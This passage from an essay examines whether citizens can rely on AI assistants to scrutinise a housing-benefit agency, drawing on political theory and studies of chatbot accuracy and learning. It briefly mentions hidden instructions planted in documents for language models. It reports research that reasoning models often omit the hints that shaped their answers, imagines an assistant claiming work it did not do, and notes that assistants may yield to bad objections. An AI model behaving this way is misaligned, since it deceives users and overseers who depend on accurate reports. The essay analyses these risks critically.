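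An assistant can easily seem knowledgeable. It is harder for the tenant to tell whether it serves her interests, because she would have to know what its developer wants as well as how the software behaves. If she can't find this out, she depends on someone else being able to verify the assistant's reports and penalise the developer for misleading ones.

### Evidence from real and mock elections

Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, studied whether cues can substitute for knowledge in a real vote. In November 1988 Californians faced five competing ballot initiatives on insurance reform. The campaigns cost over $80 million. Insurers supplied most of it, some through groups that looked like consumer organisations. Lupia surveyed 339 voters leaving polling places in Los Angeles County, asking which policies each initiative would bring in and whether they knew the insurance industry's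 position on it.

Voters who knew little about the five initiatives but knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like those who knew both, differing by at most 2.4 percentage points on any initiative. Voters who knew neither differed from the best-informed group by 8 to 49 points, with the largest gap on Proposition 103. Voters who knew the contents but not the industry's position differed from that group by up to 26 points. Knowing who wanted a measure seems to have helped at least as much as knowing what was in it.

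The near-perfect match is partly due to how Lupia scored knowledge. He counted a blank as a correct "no", and more than half of a set of plausible simulated guessers would have qualified as well informed. The main pattern is weaker but still holds on a scale that adds points for correct positive answers and subtracts them for wrong ones. On that scale, the gap grows to between 3 and 8 points for voters who relied on the cue, and is between 11 and 36 points for those with neither cue nor knowledge.

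The standard of comparison is also doubtful, because it assumes that better-informed voters vote in line with their own preferences. In surveys about a later Californian measure, Proposition 7, knowing the facts did not make voters any better at this. Agreeing with well-informed voters may therefore be a poor sign of having chosen well.

In *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, Lau and Redlawsk (2001) ran mock presidential campaigns on computers and recorded which information participants opened, to see when they relied on five common shortcuts, including a candidate's party, endorsements and appearance. They counted a vote as correct if it matched what the person would have chosen with full information. Almost everyone used shortcuts at times, especially when the choice was complicated. Shortcuts generally made political experts more likely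 to vote correctly and novices less likely, though in one of the situations studied they could mislead even experts.

These results are consistent if a shortcut works only for someone who knows what it stands for. Californians didn't need to read the initiatives, but they needed to know that insurers and policyholders wanted different things. A voter who didn't know this could have taken the industry's endorsement as a recommendation. Similarly, an assistant's report is a useful cue for a tenant who knows how the assistant's developer makes money and which subjects the assistant handles badly.

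The ballots also gave voters a fixed date, a yes-or-no question and a well-known interest group on one side. The tenant has none of these when the housing-benefit agency updates its income model, and nobody campaigns over the update. Newswise (1998) quotes Lupia and McCubbins as saying that reasoned choice "requires the ability to predict the consequences of actions", not full information. By that standard, the tenant needn't know how the income model works, but she does need some way to tell how replacing it would affect her.

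### Choosing aims and leaving the means to experts

*Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (Christiano 2012) argues that citizens should choose society's aims, including how to trade one against another, and can leave the means to experts and officials. Citizens then need some assurance that the experts are pursuing those aims. Christiano thinks this can come partly from competition among experts and parties, and partly from overlapping knowledge. For example, a politician who couldn't do an economist's research may be able to understand a policy adviser, who can understand the economist.

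This division is attractive because citizens can supply what it requires of them. It is hard to apply when a technical setting hides an aim, as one could in the benefit formula. If the agency aims to pay tenants what they are entitled to and to avoid overpaying them, the programmers still have to decide how bad one error is compared with the other. They might treat a pound overpaid as three times as bad as a pound underpaid.

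With this setting, the system's best income estimate is one that the tenant's true earnings will exceed only one month in four. Raising that estimate by a pound has a one-in-four chance of avoiding a penalty of three and a three-in-four chance of adding a penalty of one, so moving it either way gains nothing. For a tenant who earns £1,200 every month, the estimate is £1,200 whatever the setting. For one whose monthly earnings are equally likely to fall anywhere between £1,000 and £1,400, it is £1,300. If benefit falls by 60p for each extra pound of expected income, the second tenant gets £60 a month less than the first, although they earn the same on average.

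Under Christiano's principle, citizens should set the three-to-one ratio because it is a trade-off between two aims. In practice, a programmer may have chosen it, or accepted the software's default, without anyone noticing that the decision was political. The ratio may not appear in the published rules.

Few citizens could interpret the setting alone, but if the agency disclosed it, an assistant could tell the tenant that the system guards against overpayment at the expense of people with irregular wages. She can judge that policy without knowing any statistics, but she needs to understand the trade-off, including that a more generous estimate could put some tenants in debt because they may have to repay overpayments later. The assistant could also have described the setting as careful with public money, which would be equally true. She is less likely to be steered by the choice of words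 if she can say for herself who gains and who loses.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, deals with a different part of the problem, which is how laypeople can tell which experts to believe. She proposes that they judge the experts, since they can't judge the science:

- **Expertise.** Active researchers in the relevant field rank above scientists from other fields, who rank above people with no scientific training.
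- **Honesty.** Conflicts of interest, misleading quotation and past fraud count against a source.
- **Responsibility.** A trustworthy expert submits work to peer review and answers criticism. It counts against her if she keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it.
- **Consensus.** Laypeople should look for agreement among the qualified experts and hold back when there is none.

Anderson thinks that anyone with an ordinary secondary education and access to the web can apply these tests. Her main example is climate change, where they work well because thousands of scientists publish research that others can examine. She recognises that many people still reach the wrong conclusion and looks for the reasons in their social and media surroundings.

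The benefit formula is a much harder case. The people who understand it best probably work for the agency or its supplier, which gives them a conflict of interest. They may have published nothing for outsiders to review, and if only one team has examined the system, there is no consensus to consult.

Anderson's test of responsibility also applies to the assistant, since the tenant can see whether it answers an objection or repeats itself. The tenant has to apply the test more cautiously than with a scientist, though, because an assistant may give in to a bad objection as readily as to a good one.

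### Arguments for the citizen's own grasp

Christiano and Anderson both try to show how little a citizen needs to understand. Other philosophers think she can lose something by relying on experts, even when the experts are right.

Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, objects to blind deference, which means accepting whatever others decide without being able to scrutinise or influence it. She applies this objection to rule by experts and to some proposals for empowering citizens' assemblies. A decision made without the public may be better than one the public would have made, but people then have to live under laws they can't see as their own. Such a decision may also fail in practice, because many policies work only if people change how they behave, and they are less likely to do so if nobody has persuaded them. Lafont concludes that a community can't improve its politics by leaving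 most of its members behind.

Defenders of delegation can answer that deference is rarely blind. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can ask questions, get a second opinion or sue. Lafont accepts that citizens may defer when they keep effective ways to hold decision-makers to account, so the disagreement is partly about how much control is enough. The tenant's deference isn't blind if she can question her assistant, compare its report with the agency's documents and take the dispute to a tribunal, but it is nearly blind if she depends on that assistant for all three.

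In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that explanations matter because people have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions about them. This includes contesting past decisions and planning for future ones. A tenant who knows why her payment fell can challenge a mistake. If she also knows how the agency will treat overtime, she can decide whether next month's extra shifts are worth taking. An institution that hides its rules prevents people from doing either.

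People often rely on others to argue their case. A defendant who understands very little of the law can still get a fair trial if she has a good lawyer, and she would be worse off if she had to represent herself. The same reasoning applies to appeals, where a tenant with poor literacy or no spare time may be far better protected by an assistant than by a right to an explanation she can't use. Even so, she has to tell her advocate what she wants, and an advocate who explains nothing can't get proper instructions. Planning is harder to hand over than an appeal. The assistant can warn her that an extra shift will cut her benefit, but whether the shift is worth taking depends on how she values the money, her time and her relations with colleagues.

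Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from the political community rather than from the person a decision affects, as Vredenburgh does. He argues that those who exercise power must have the authority to do so and must follow proper procedures, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that they do. A body that governs with secret or inscrutable computer systems therefore owes the public an explanation of how it decides, even if every tenant is receiving the right amount.

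Lazar's condition allows delegation because it requires only that reasonably competent people *can* find out, which may be true even if most never try. Auditors, journalists and a few determined tenants might be enough, and assistants could add to their number. But the agency can't meet its duty by pointing to what assistants work out. An assistant that infers the agency's reasons from its past decisions may get them wrong, and the agency would still not have committed to any reasons the public could hold it to.

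Vredenburgh's argument gives the tenant the strongest reason to understand her own case, and Lazar's gives her the least reason to study the agency's policies herself. Lafont's falls between them because it depends on whether she has other routes to scrutiny that she could use.

### What AI agents could take over

Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar apply similar concerns to AI in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They consider agents that can do a wide range of digital tasks as well as competent or expert humans, but still need people to assign their work and oversee them. They try to identify which features of such agents would help democracy and which would harm it, without predicting whether the overall effect will be good.

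Lazar and Cuéllar suggest three overlapping roles for AI agents. Cognitive prosthetics would help people pursue their existing goals or work out what their goals should be, for instance by finding information relevant to a democratic decision. Shields would protect people from surveillance, manipulation and cyberattacks. Advocates would assert a person's rights and ensure that decision-makers consider her interests. Lazar and Cuéllar expect advocates to be most effective collectively. A tenants' association could use advocates to consult far more members than its staff could call, and to coordinate a response to the agency. The assistant that reads the tenant's letters is mainly a prosthetic, and becomes an advocate when it drafts her appeal.

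Lazar and Cuéllar then discuss three problems that the political theorist Mark Warren says democratic institutions have to solve. The first is inclusion. They think people have reasons to take part that only taking part themselves can satisfy, and that others have reasons to include them that a substitute can't satisfy. If AI proxies spoke for a minority that nobody had invited, the minority would still be excluded.

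Their concern about forming a shared agenda is close to the one AI Frontiers raised about proxies arguing in people's place. Software could find where existing preferences overlap, but much of the value lies in citizens coming to take account of interests they had ignored, and they can't do that if they aren't there.

Lazar and Cuéllar argue that people on the losing side of a collective decision can reasonably be expected to accept it only if they can see how it was reached and challenge it, so the procedure has to be simple and transparent. AI systems based on deep learning are too complex for this, and publishing their internal settings wouldn't help most citizens. Lazar and Cuéllar criticise "computational democracy" schemes for treating democracy as a way of calculating what the electorate wants, when its task is to settle competing claims fairly.

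These arguments are strongest against voting proxies and weaker against an assistant that only reads. If the tenant's assistant briefs her before a public meeting on housing benefit and she attends, she is still included, and other people there can still change her mind. The argument about losers applies more strongly to her. If her side loses and only her assistant can tell her whether the procedure was fair, her reason to accept the result is only as good as her reason to trust the assistant. But most voters couldn't explain how a legislature passes its budget either, and they accept the outcome partly because parties and journalists they trust would have protested if something had gone wrong. An assistant could also warn of abuses, though unlike a party, it may have no rivals who want to expose the ones it doesn't report.

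### What each task asks of the citizen

The last element in Bovens's definition of accountability is the possibility of consequences, which can do harm when a rational but poorly informed public rewards the wrong conduct. Suppose the news covers overpayments but not underpayments. A minister who wants to keep her job then has a reason to prefer the three-to-one ratio, even if she thinks it unfair, and more pressure from voters would strengthen that reason. An assistant that reported both kinds of error could help if voters paid attention to both.

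The table divides oversight into five tasks. It assumes that the assistant is competent and that the agency publishes what the law requires.

| Task | What the tenant can hand over | What she still needs herself |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that something is wrong | Checking each payment against the rules and watching for changes in policy | Good reasons to think the assistant is accurate and has no motive to mislead her, plus facts that only she knows, such as why she worked extra shifts |
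| Explaining why it happened | Finding the relevant rule, comparing records and tracing the agency's reasons | In her own case, enough understanding to see whether the explanation fits the facts. On policy, enough to ask useful questions and notice when an answer avoids them |
| Judging whether it is acceptable | Finding trade-offs hidden in technical settings and working out who gains and loses | A grasp of the trade-off and her own view of it, though not of the statistics |
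| Contesting it | Drafting an appeal, citing the rule and presenting the legal argument | In an appeal, the ability to confirm the facts and say what outcome she wants. In public debate, enough understanding to answer people who disagree |
| Sanctioning those responsible | Keeping a record of conduct and bringing it to a court, auditor or parliament that can act | When she votes, a correct idea of who was responsible and whether their conduct was bad or only looked bad |

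## How an assistant follows an institution, and where it goes wrong

An assistant can take over part of the tenant's oversight only if it does the work well. To tell her why her payment fell, it has to obtain records, choose the relevant ones, interpret them and report what it found. She may then want it to act. Each step depends on the one before, so careful reading can't make up for a document the assistant never had.

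| Step | What the assistant starts with | What it produces | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining records | The tenant's letters and permission, public websites, legal rights to ask for more | A file on her case and on the agency | The document that matters is secret, out of date or was never written |
| Choosing what matters | The file and some idea of what she cares about | A short list of passages or decisions | It misses a real problem or raises too many false alarms |
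| Interpreting | The chosen passages | An account of what the agency did and why | It mistakes who had the power to decide, or presents a guess as the agency's reason |
| Reporting | That account | A few sentences for the tenant | Old figures, wrong sources, too much confidence |
| Acting | The report and her instructions | An appeal or a request for documents | A wrong deadline, a ground that doesn't exist, an appeal not worth making |

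### Obtaining records

The tenant already has her decision letter and pay slips. For anything the agency hasn't published, she depends on what the law lets her demand. Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public body for information it has recorded, and the body normally has 20 working days to answer. It can refuse if the search would cost too much or if an exemption applies, for example to protect a supplier's trade secrets. If a programmer accepted the software's default for weighing overpayments against underpayments and nobody wrote down why, the agency has no explanation to release. The Act doesn't cover most private firms, so she can't make the same request to the company that built the income model.

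Data-protection law does apply to private firms, but it gives her access only to her own data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British version, an organisation normally has a month to give her a copy. The copy should show which income figures the agency used, and therefore whether it counted the overtime as regular pay. She can't use it to find out whether other people with irregular wages fare worse, because she has no right to see their files.

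She can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. These rules were written for decisions with no real human involvement, and the agency can point out that its caseworkers are allowed to override the system. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A caseworker who almost never overrides the system seems to rely on it in much the same way.

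*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. If the tenant lived in the EU, the agency would have to give her "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for deciding on public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

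Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it isn't yet clear how useful it is. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the Act's rules on which systems count as high-risk. For systems on the Annex III list, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. An agency could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so it has nothing to explain. The tenant could reply that the list already exists and that legislators left Article 86 unchanged when they postponed the other rules.

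The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. An agency with an older system might argue that it doesn't have to give explanations until then.

Even a willing agency would explain only its decision about the tenant. She would probably learn that the system had estimated her future income and that the estimate set her payment. She might not learn that the system treated an overpaid pound as three times as bad as an underpaid one. The amended Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents that authorities hold about a system when they need them for their work, so an equality body could obtain papers that the tenant and her assistant can't.

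All these rights belong to people, not software. The assistant can draft a request and send it with her authority, but the agency may first ask for proof of who she is. Software already makes this stage much easier. The British charity mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that sends freedom-of-information requests for its users and publishes the replies, so an assistant can look for an existing answer before sending a new request.

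### Choosing what matters

A file on a housing-benefit agency could run to thousands of pages, and the assistant has to decide which few to tell the tenant about. There are still few results from civic groups that use AI for this. mySociety's *AI and government* describes the charity's own work with large text datasets as an experiment and gives no results.

An older example is Serenata de Amor, a project that volunteers started in Brazil in 2016. Its program, Rosie, searched the expense claims of members of the Chamber of Deputies for suspicious items, such as implausibly expensive meals. People reviewed what Rosie flagged, and in early 2017 the project reported more than 600 claims, by over 200 deputies, to the Chamber. The conditions were unusually good because Brazil publishes the claims, written rules limit what deputies may spend, and anyone can tell whether a restaurant bill is absurd.

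The tenant's assistant has a harder job because benefit decisions are private. Rosie could compare one deputy's lunch bill with thousands of others, while the assistant has only one tenant's payments. It can find that the agency broke its own rule in her case, but it can't easily tell whether the mistake is part of a pattern without seeing other tenants' cases.

The assistant may also look in the wrong place. If a tenant asks why her payment fell, it will probably search for passages about income and payments, but the agency's reason for choosing a cautious system might be in a purchasing document that never mentions tenants.

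Institutions can write their records with AI assistants in mind. An agency could number its rules, date every change and publish its audit figures in tables that software can use. It could also put a flattering summary where software is likely to pick it up, scatter the awkward figures across appendices, or publish them as poor scans. A document can even contain hidden instructions for how a language model should describe it. A record slanted without hidden instructions could contain only true statements, and a person reading it might notice nothing odd.

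### Interpreting the records

An auditor's report, a minister's speech and a regulation may all call for cautious income estimates, but only the regulation binds the agency. An assistant that treats them alike might lead the tenant to appeal against advice, or to complain to a caseworker about something only the minister can change.

Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, argue that language models are prone to this kind of confusion. A model learns from a judge's ruling and from a forum post about sentencing in the same way, by predicting the next piece of text. The ruling is binding because of who gave it and with what authority, and they think this is mostly lost in training. In their example of a fight at school, a student asks what to do, a teacher asks how to document the incident, and the principal asks which punishments the district's policy allows. A model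 can answer all three fluently and still treat the policy as optional advice.

Their experiment examined the internal activity of three small open models: Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3. They gave each model 100 everyday situations, such as a neighbour who has just lost her spouse, in two versions that differed by one word. In the test of role, one version told the model to pretend to be a "communal" person and the other an "independent" person. They used the main difference in internal activity between the versions to make a scale on which 0 meant independent and 1 meant communal. They then scored 35 new situations whose wording suggested neither role. The average scores were −0.047, 0.008 and −0.039, all very close to the independent end.

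Responsibility and purpose also fell below the midpoint in every model when compared with independence. Honesty, measured by the same method, scored 0.707 in Llama 2 and 0.905 in the newer Llama 3. Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers have trained models to be honest without training them to recognise civic roles.

This only weakly supports their argument about institutions. The situations deliberately contained no institutional vocabulary, so the scores suggest how a model approaches a grieving neighbour, but not whether it has learned that a caseworker can override a payment. Ceresa and Ceresa say that they measured representations rather than behaviour, and that larger models may differ. The models they tested are much smaller and older than those in current assistants. A more useful test for the tenant would be to give an assistant an agency's documents and ask it who set a rule,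 who can change it and who is accountable for it.

An assistant can also give a reason that isn't in the records. If the agency bought its system a few months after a critical audit, the audit is a plausible cause, but the dates alone don't prove it. The tenant might ask the assistant to show its reasoning, since many models now write out their steps before answering.

Those written steps can be misleading. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the answer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but the tenant's assistant could write that it had compared her pay slips with the rule when it had actually taken the explanation from another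 claimant's complaint online.

She is therefore safer treating the written reasoning as a list of things to check than as a record of how the assistant reached its answer. If the assistant cites a pay slip and a paragraph of the rules, she can compare the two regardless of why it cited them.

### Reporting what it found

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, with significant problems in 31 per cent of answers, some of which credited a publisher with a false claim it hadn't made. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20 per cent.

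Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, which raised the average considerably; the other three assistants were all below 25 per cent. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent between its first study and this one.

A Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results, according to *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026). The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures come from answers the journalists graded in June and July 2025, so they are more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes assistants make than how often current assistants make them.

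More recently, before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) gives their results for October. A clear factual error appeared in 5.1 per cent of all answers. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example by making her miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on a third of voting questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth.

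Anthropic objected that the researchers had used Claude partly through its programming interface, where some safeguards might not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared the interface with the ordinary website and got similar results.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, reported a much higher figure for the same election, finding at least one factual error in almost 40 per cent of answers from eight models. One answer told voters in Pennsylvania that they could request a postal ballot until 3 November, although the deadline was a week earlier. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency's account of the study left out how many questions Forum AI asked and how it scored the answers.

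Differences in scoring alone could produce a gap this large. If each claim a chatbot makes has a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with two claims has about a 5 per cent chance of containing an error, and an answer with 20 claims about 40 per cent. It is unknown whether this explains the difference between the two studies. But a long report on the agency is more likely to contain a mistake than a short one of the same quality, and a percentage means little without knowing what the researchers counted.

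A British test came closer to what the tenant needs. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation. Some errors concerned public support. When asked how much money asylum seekers receive, several chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes presented the old rate as current.

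In another error, Gemini gave a plausible but wrong figure, saying that 12,210 migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, so the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, thought the main problem was that right, outdated and wrong answers all came in the same confident tone, so readers couldn't tell them apart.

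Chatbots did better against foreign propaganda. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

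New falsehoods are harder for assistants to handle. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that in October 2026 Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated a new false accusation against a Texas candidate, but referred to fact-checkers once it had been widely debunked.

Assistants seem most reliable on matters that people have already investigated and written about. They are much less reliable on an agency that replaced its income model last month and that no journalist or fact-checker is following. The tenant's case may be easier, since her assistant can read her letter and the rules directly instead of searching the web.

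People don't often check a chatbot's answers. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 4 per cent of respondents across 27 countries and territories said that they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives the figure for all respondents, most of whom don't get news from chatbots, so the share among regular users is probably higher.

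### Acting on the report

When a tenant uses a report in an appeal, a mistake in it can cost her money. The errors about election deadlines are relevant here because appeals have deadlines too, and a tenant who relies on a wrong one may lose her right to be heard. An assistant might also cite a rule that the agency has since repealed, or request a review that ends up lowering her payment.

One of the more promising uses of an AI assistant is helping patients write an appeal when an American health insurer refuses to pay for treatment, as services such as Claimable do. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims, and that insurers reversed 44 per cent of the denials that were appealed. A service that makes appealing easier could therefore do a lot of good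 even if its letters were no better than the patients' own. A high success rate would not show that the letters are better, because many appeals succeed anyway and a company can choose which patients to take on. To show that, the company would need to compare similar cases with and without its help.

These patients know the insurer has turned them down. The tenant may not know anything is wrong until her assistant alerts her, so she also has to judge whether the alert is worth acting on.

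Suppose, with made-up figures, that the agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Assistants check every decision and flag 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only about 15 per cent of the flags (900 of 5,850) are right. A developer could honestly advertise that the assistants classify 95 per cent of all decisions correctly, yet most tenants who receive a flag have been paid the right amount. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than true ones.

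The alert is still useful to someone who can check it, since it raises the chance of an error from 1 per cent to 15. The warehouse worker can compare her pay slips with the agency's estimate in a few minutes. If checks like hers cleared nine in ten of the false alarms and kept all the true ones, 495 false alarms would remain beside the 900 real errors, and about 65 per cent of the remaining alerts would be correct.

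A tenant who can't check might reasonably appeal anyway. If a wrong decision costs her £1,440 a year and an appeal always corrects it, a 15 per cent chance of success is worth about £220, which may justify an evening's work. But if all 5,850 flagged tenants appealed, the agency would receive 4,950 appeals against correct decisions, and the 900 underpaid tenants would wait longer for their money.

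Even if she knows the assistant's error rates, she can't work out how far to trust the flag without also knowing how often the agency makes mistakes, which is part of what she wanted the assistant to find out. If the agency got 10 per cent of its decisions wrong, the same assistants would raise 9,000 true alarms and 4,500 false ones, so two flags in three would be right.

An appeal at least ends in a decision, which gives her some evidence of whether the alert was right. An alert about policy may never be tested this way. If her assistant warns that the agency has quietly changed its model in a way that hurts people with irregular wages, she has no pay slip to check the warning against, and no tribunal has to rule on it. She might learn to ignore such warnings and miss a true one, or believe them all and vote against a minister for something the agency never did.

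## What citizens learn when an assistant does the reading

After a few years with an assistant, the tenant might judge its warnings better because she has learned how the agency works. Or she might have many correct beliefs about the agency that she can't explain or apply to a new case. She might also feel that she understands the agency when she doesn't. That would be the worst outcome for oversight, because people rarely ask about things they think they understand.

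### Overrating one's own grasp

Psychologists were studying this false sense of understanding long before chatbots. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out, step by step, how each one worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, probably because people can tell at once whether they remember a name. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found a similar drop in ratings when people had to explain how political policies would work.

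Knowing that somebody else understands a thing can make people feel that they understand it too. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about invented natural phenomena. People rated their own understanding higher if they heard that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though they learned nothing about the explanation. This didn't happen when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so the effect seems to depend on having access to the knowledge. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who had just searched the internet for explanations thought themselves better able to explain unrelated subjects.

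These results suggest that the tenant will overrate her own knowledge of the agency, because an assistant gives her constant access to information about it. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied a similar situation with 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers. They showed people without technical training how much each factor had contributed to individual decisions by an AI system. Participants used these explanations to form a picture of the whole system, but became less sure that they understood it when the researchers tested them on it. The assistant's report about holiday overtime also explains a single decision, and the tenant could easily mistake it for an account of how the agency treats everyone.

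### Correct beliefs

Chatbots are fairly good at giving people correct beliefs. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey and several trials by the UK government's AI Security Institute and its partners. The survey suggested that as many as 13 per cent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election.

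In the main trial, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated all the statements again. Research strengthened belief in the true statements and weakened belief in the false ones, by nearly the same amount in both groups. The estimated effect of research was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. The 95 per cent interval for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so either could still have a modest advantage. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average and search users about 20.

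The sessions were short and used older models that mostly couldn't search the web. The trial also measured only whether people believed the right statements, not whether they could say why.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative survey experiments in the United States, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, and included a group that had no help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than that group and about as much as people who used Google. Those who engaged with ChatGPT directly also understood the material better than Google users did.

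The group without help is probably the right comparison for the agency's policies. If Downs is right, the tenant would otherwise read nothing about income models. If the assistant's reports are accurate, she will probably have more correct beliefs about policy than she would alone.

### Explaining the matter to someone else

A citizen with correct beliefs may still be unable to explain them. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of the experiments, people learned about a topic and then wrote advice on it. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four. In one, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, and learned how to do it from either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT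 group spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things, and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more similar from person to person.

To rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had simply given its users worse material, Melumad and Yun gave another 1,979 people the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. Those who read the summary still reported developing shallower knowledge. According to the press release that Price (2025) reproduced in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*, 1,501 evaluators found advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, without knowing where it came from.

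Adding live web links to the summaries didn't solve the problem. This suggests that an assistant can't keep its user informed just by citing its sources, especially since few people click through to them.

Writing advice for a friend is an imperfect test of whether someone can explain a subject in their own words, which is one part of understanding. Short advice can be good advice, and the participants' pay didn't depend on quality. A tenant who has lost £120 a month would presumably try harder. The result also seems to conflict with Taylor and Richey's finding on comprehension, but both could be right, because a summary may be easier to follow than ten web pages and still leave the reader with less to say about the subject.

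### Managing without the assistant

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Aysa Fan (2026) separates how well people do a task with AI from how much their unaided ability changes. Their performance with AI can improve while their unaided ability falls. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives an example with logic puzzles. People's results with AI overestimated how well they later did alone. Once nobody had AI, those who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help, so this gap alone doesn't show that the help harmed them.

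Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, avoided that problem by randomly assigning who could use AI. They had 52 mostly junior software engineers write code with Trio, a programming library new to them. One group had an assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the assistant group averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the engineers who coded by hand.

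People who coded by hand scored an average of 0.74 standard deviations higher than those who used an assistant. A standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of the hand coders did better than the average assistant user. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code is wrong. Assistant users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

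Of the skills involved in these trials, debugging is the closest to noticing that an explanation no longer holds. The people who coded by hand made more errors during the task and had to fix them, which may be how they learned to recognise errors. A tenant whose assistant always deals with her letters would not get that kind of practice.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but without it they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. Aysa Fan puts the loss in unaided performance at about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

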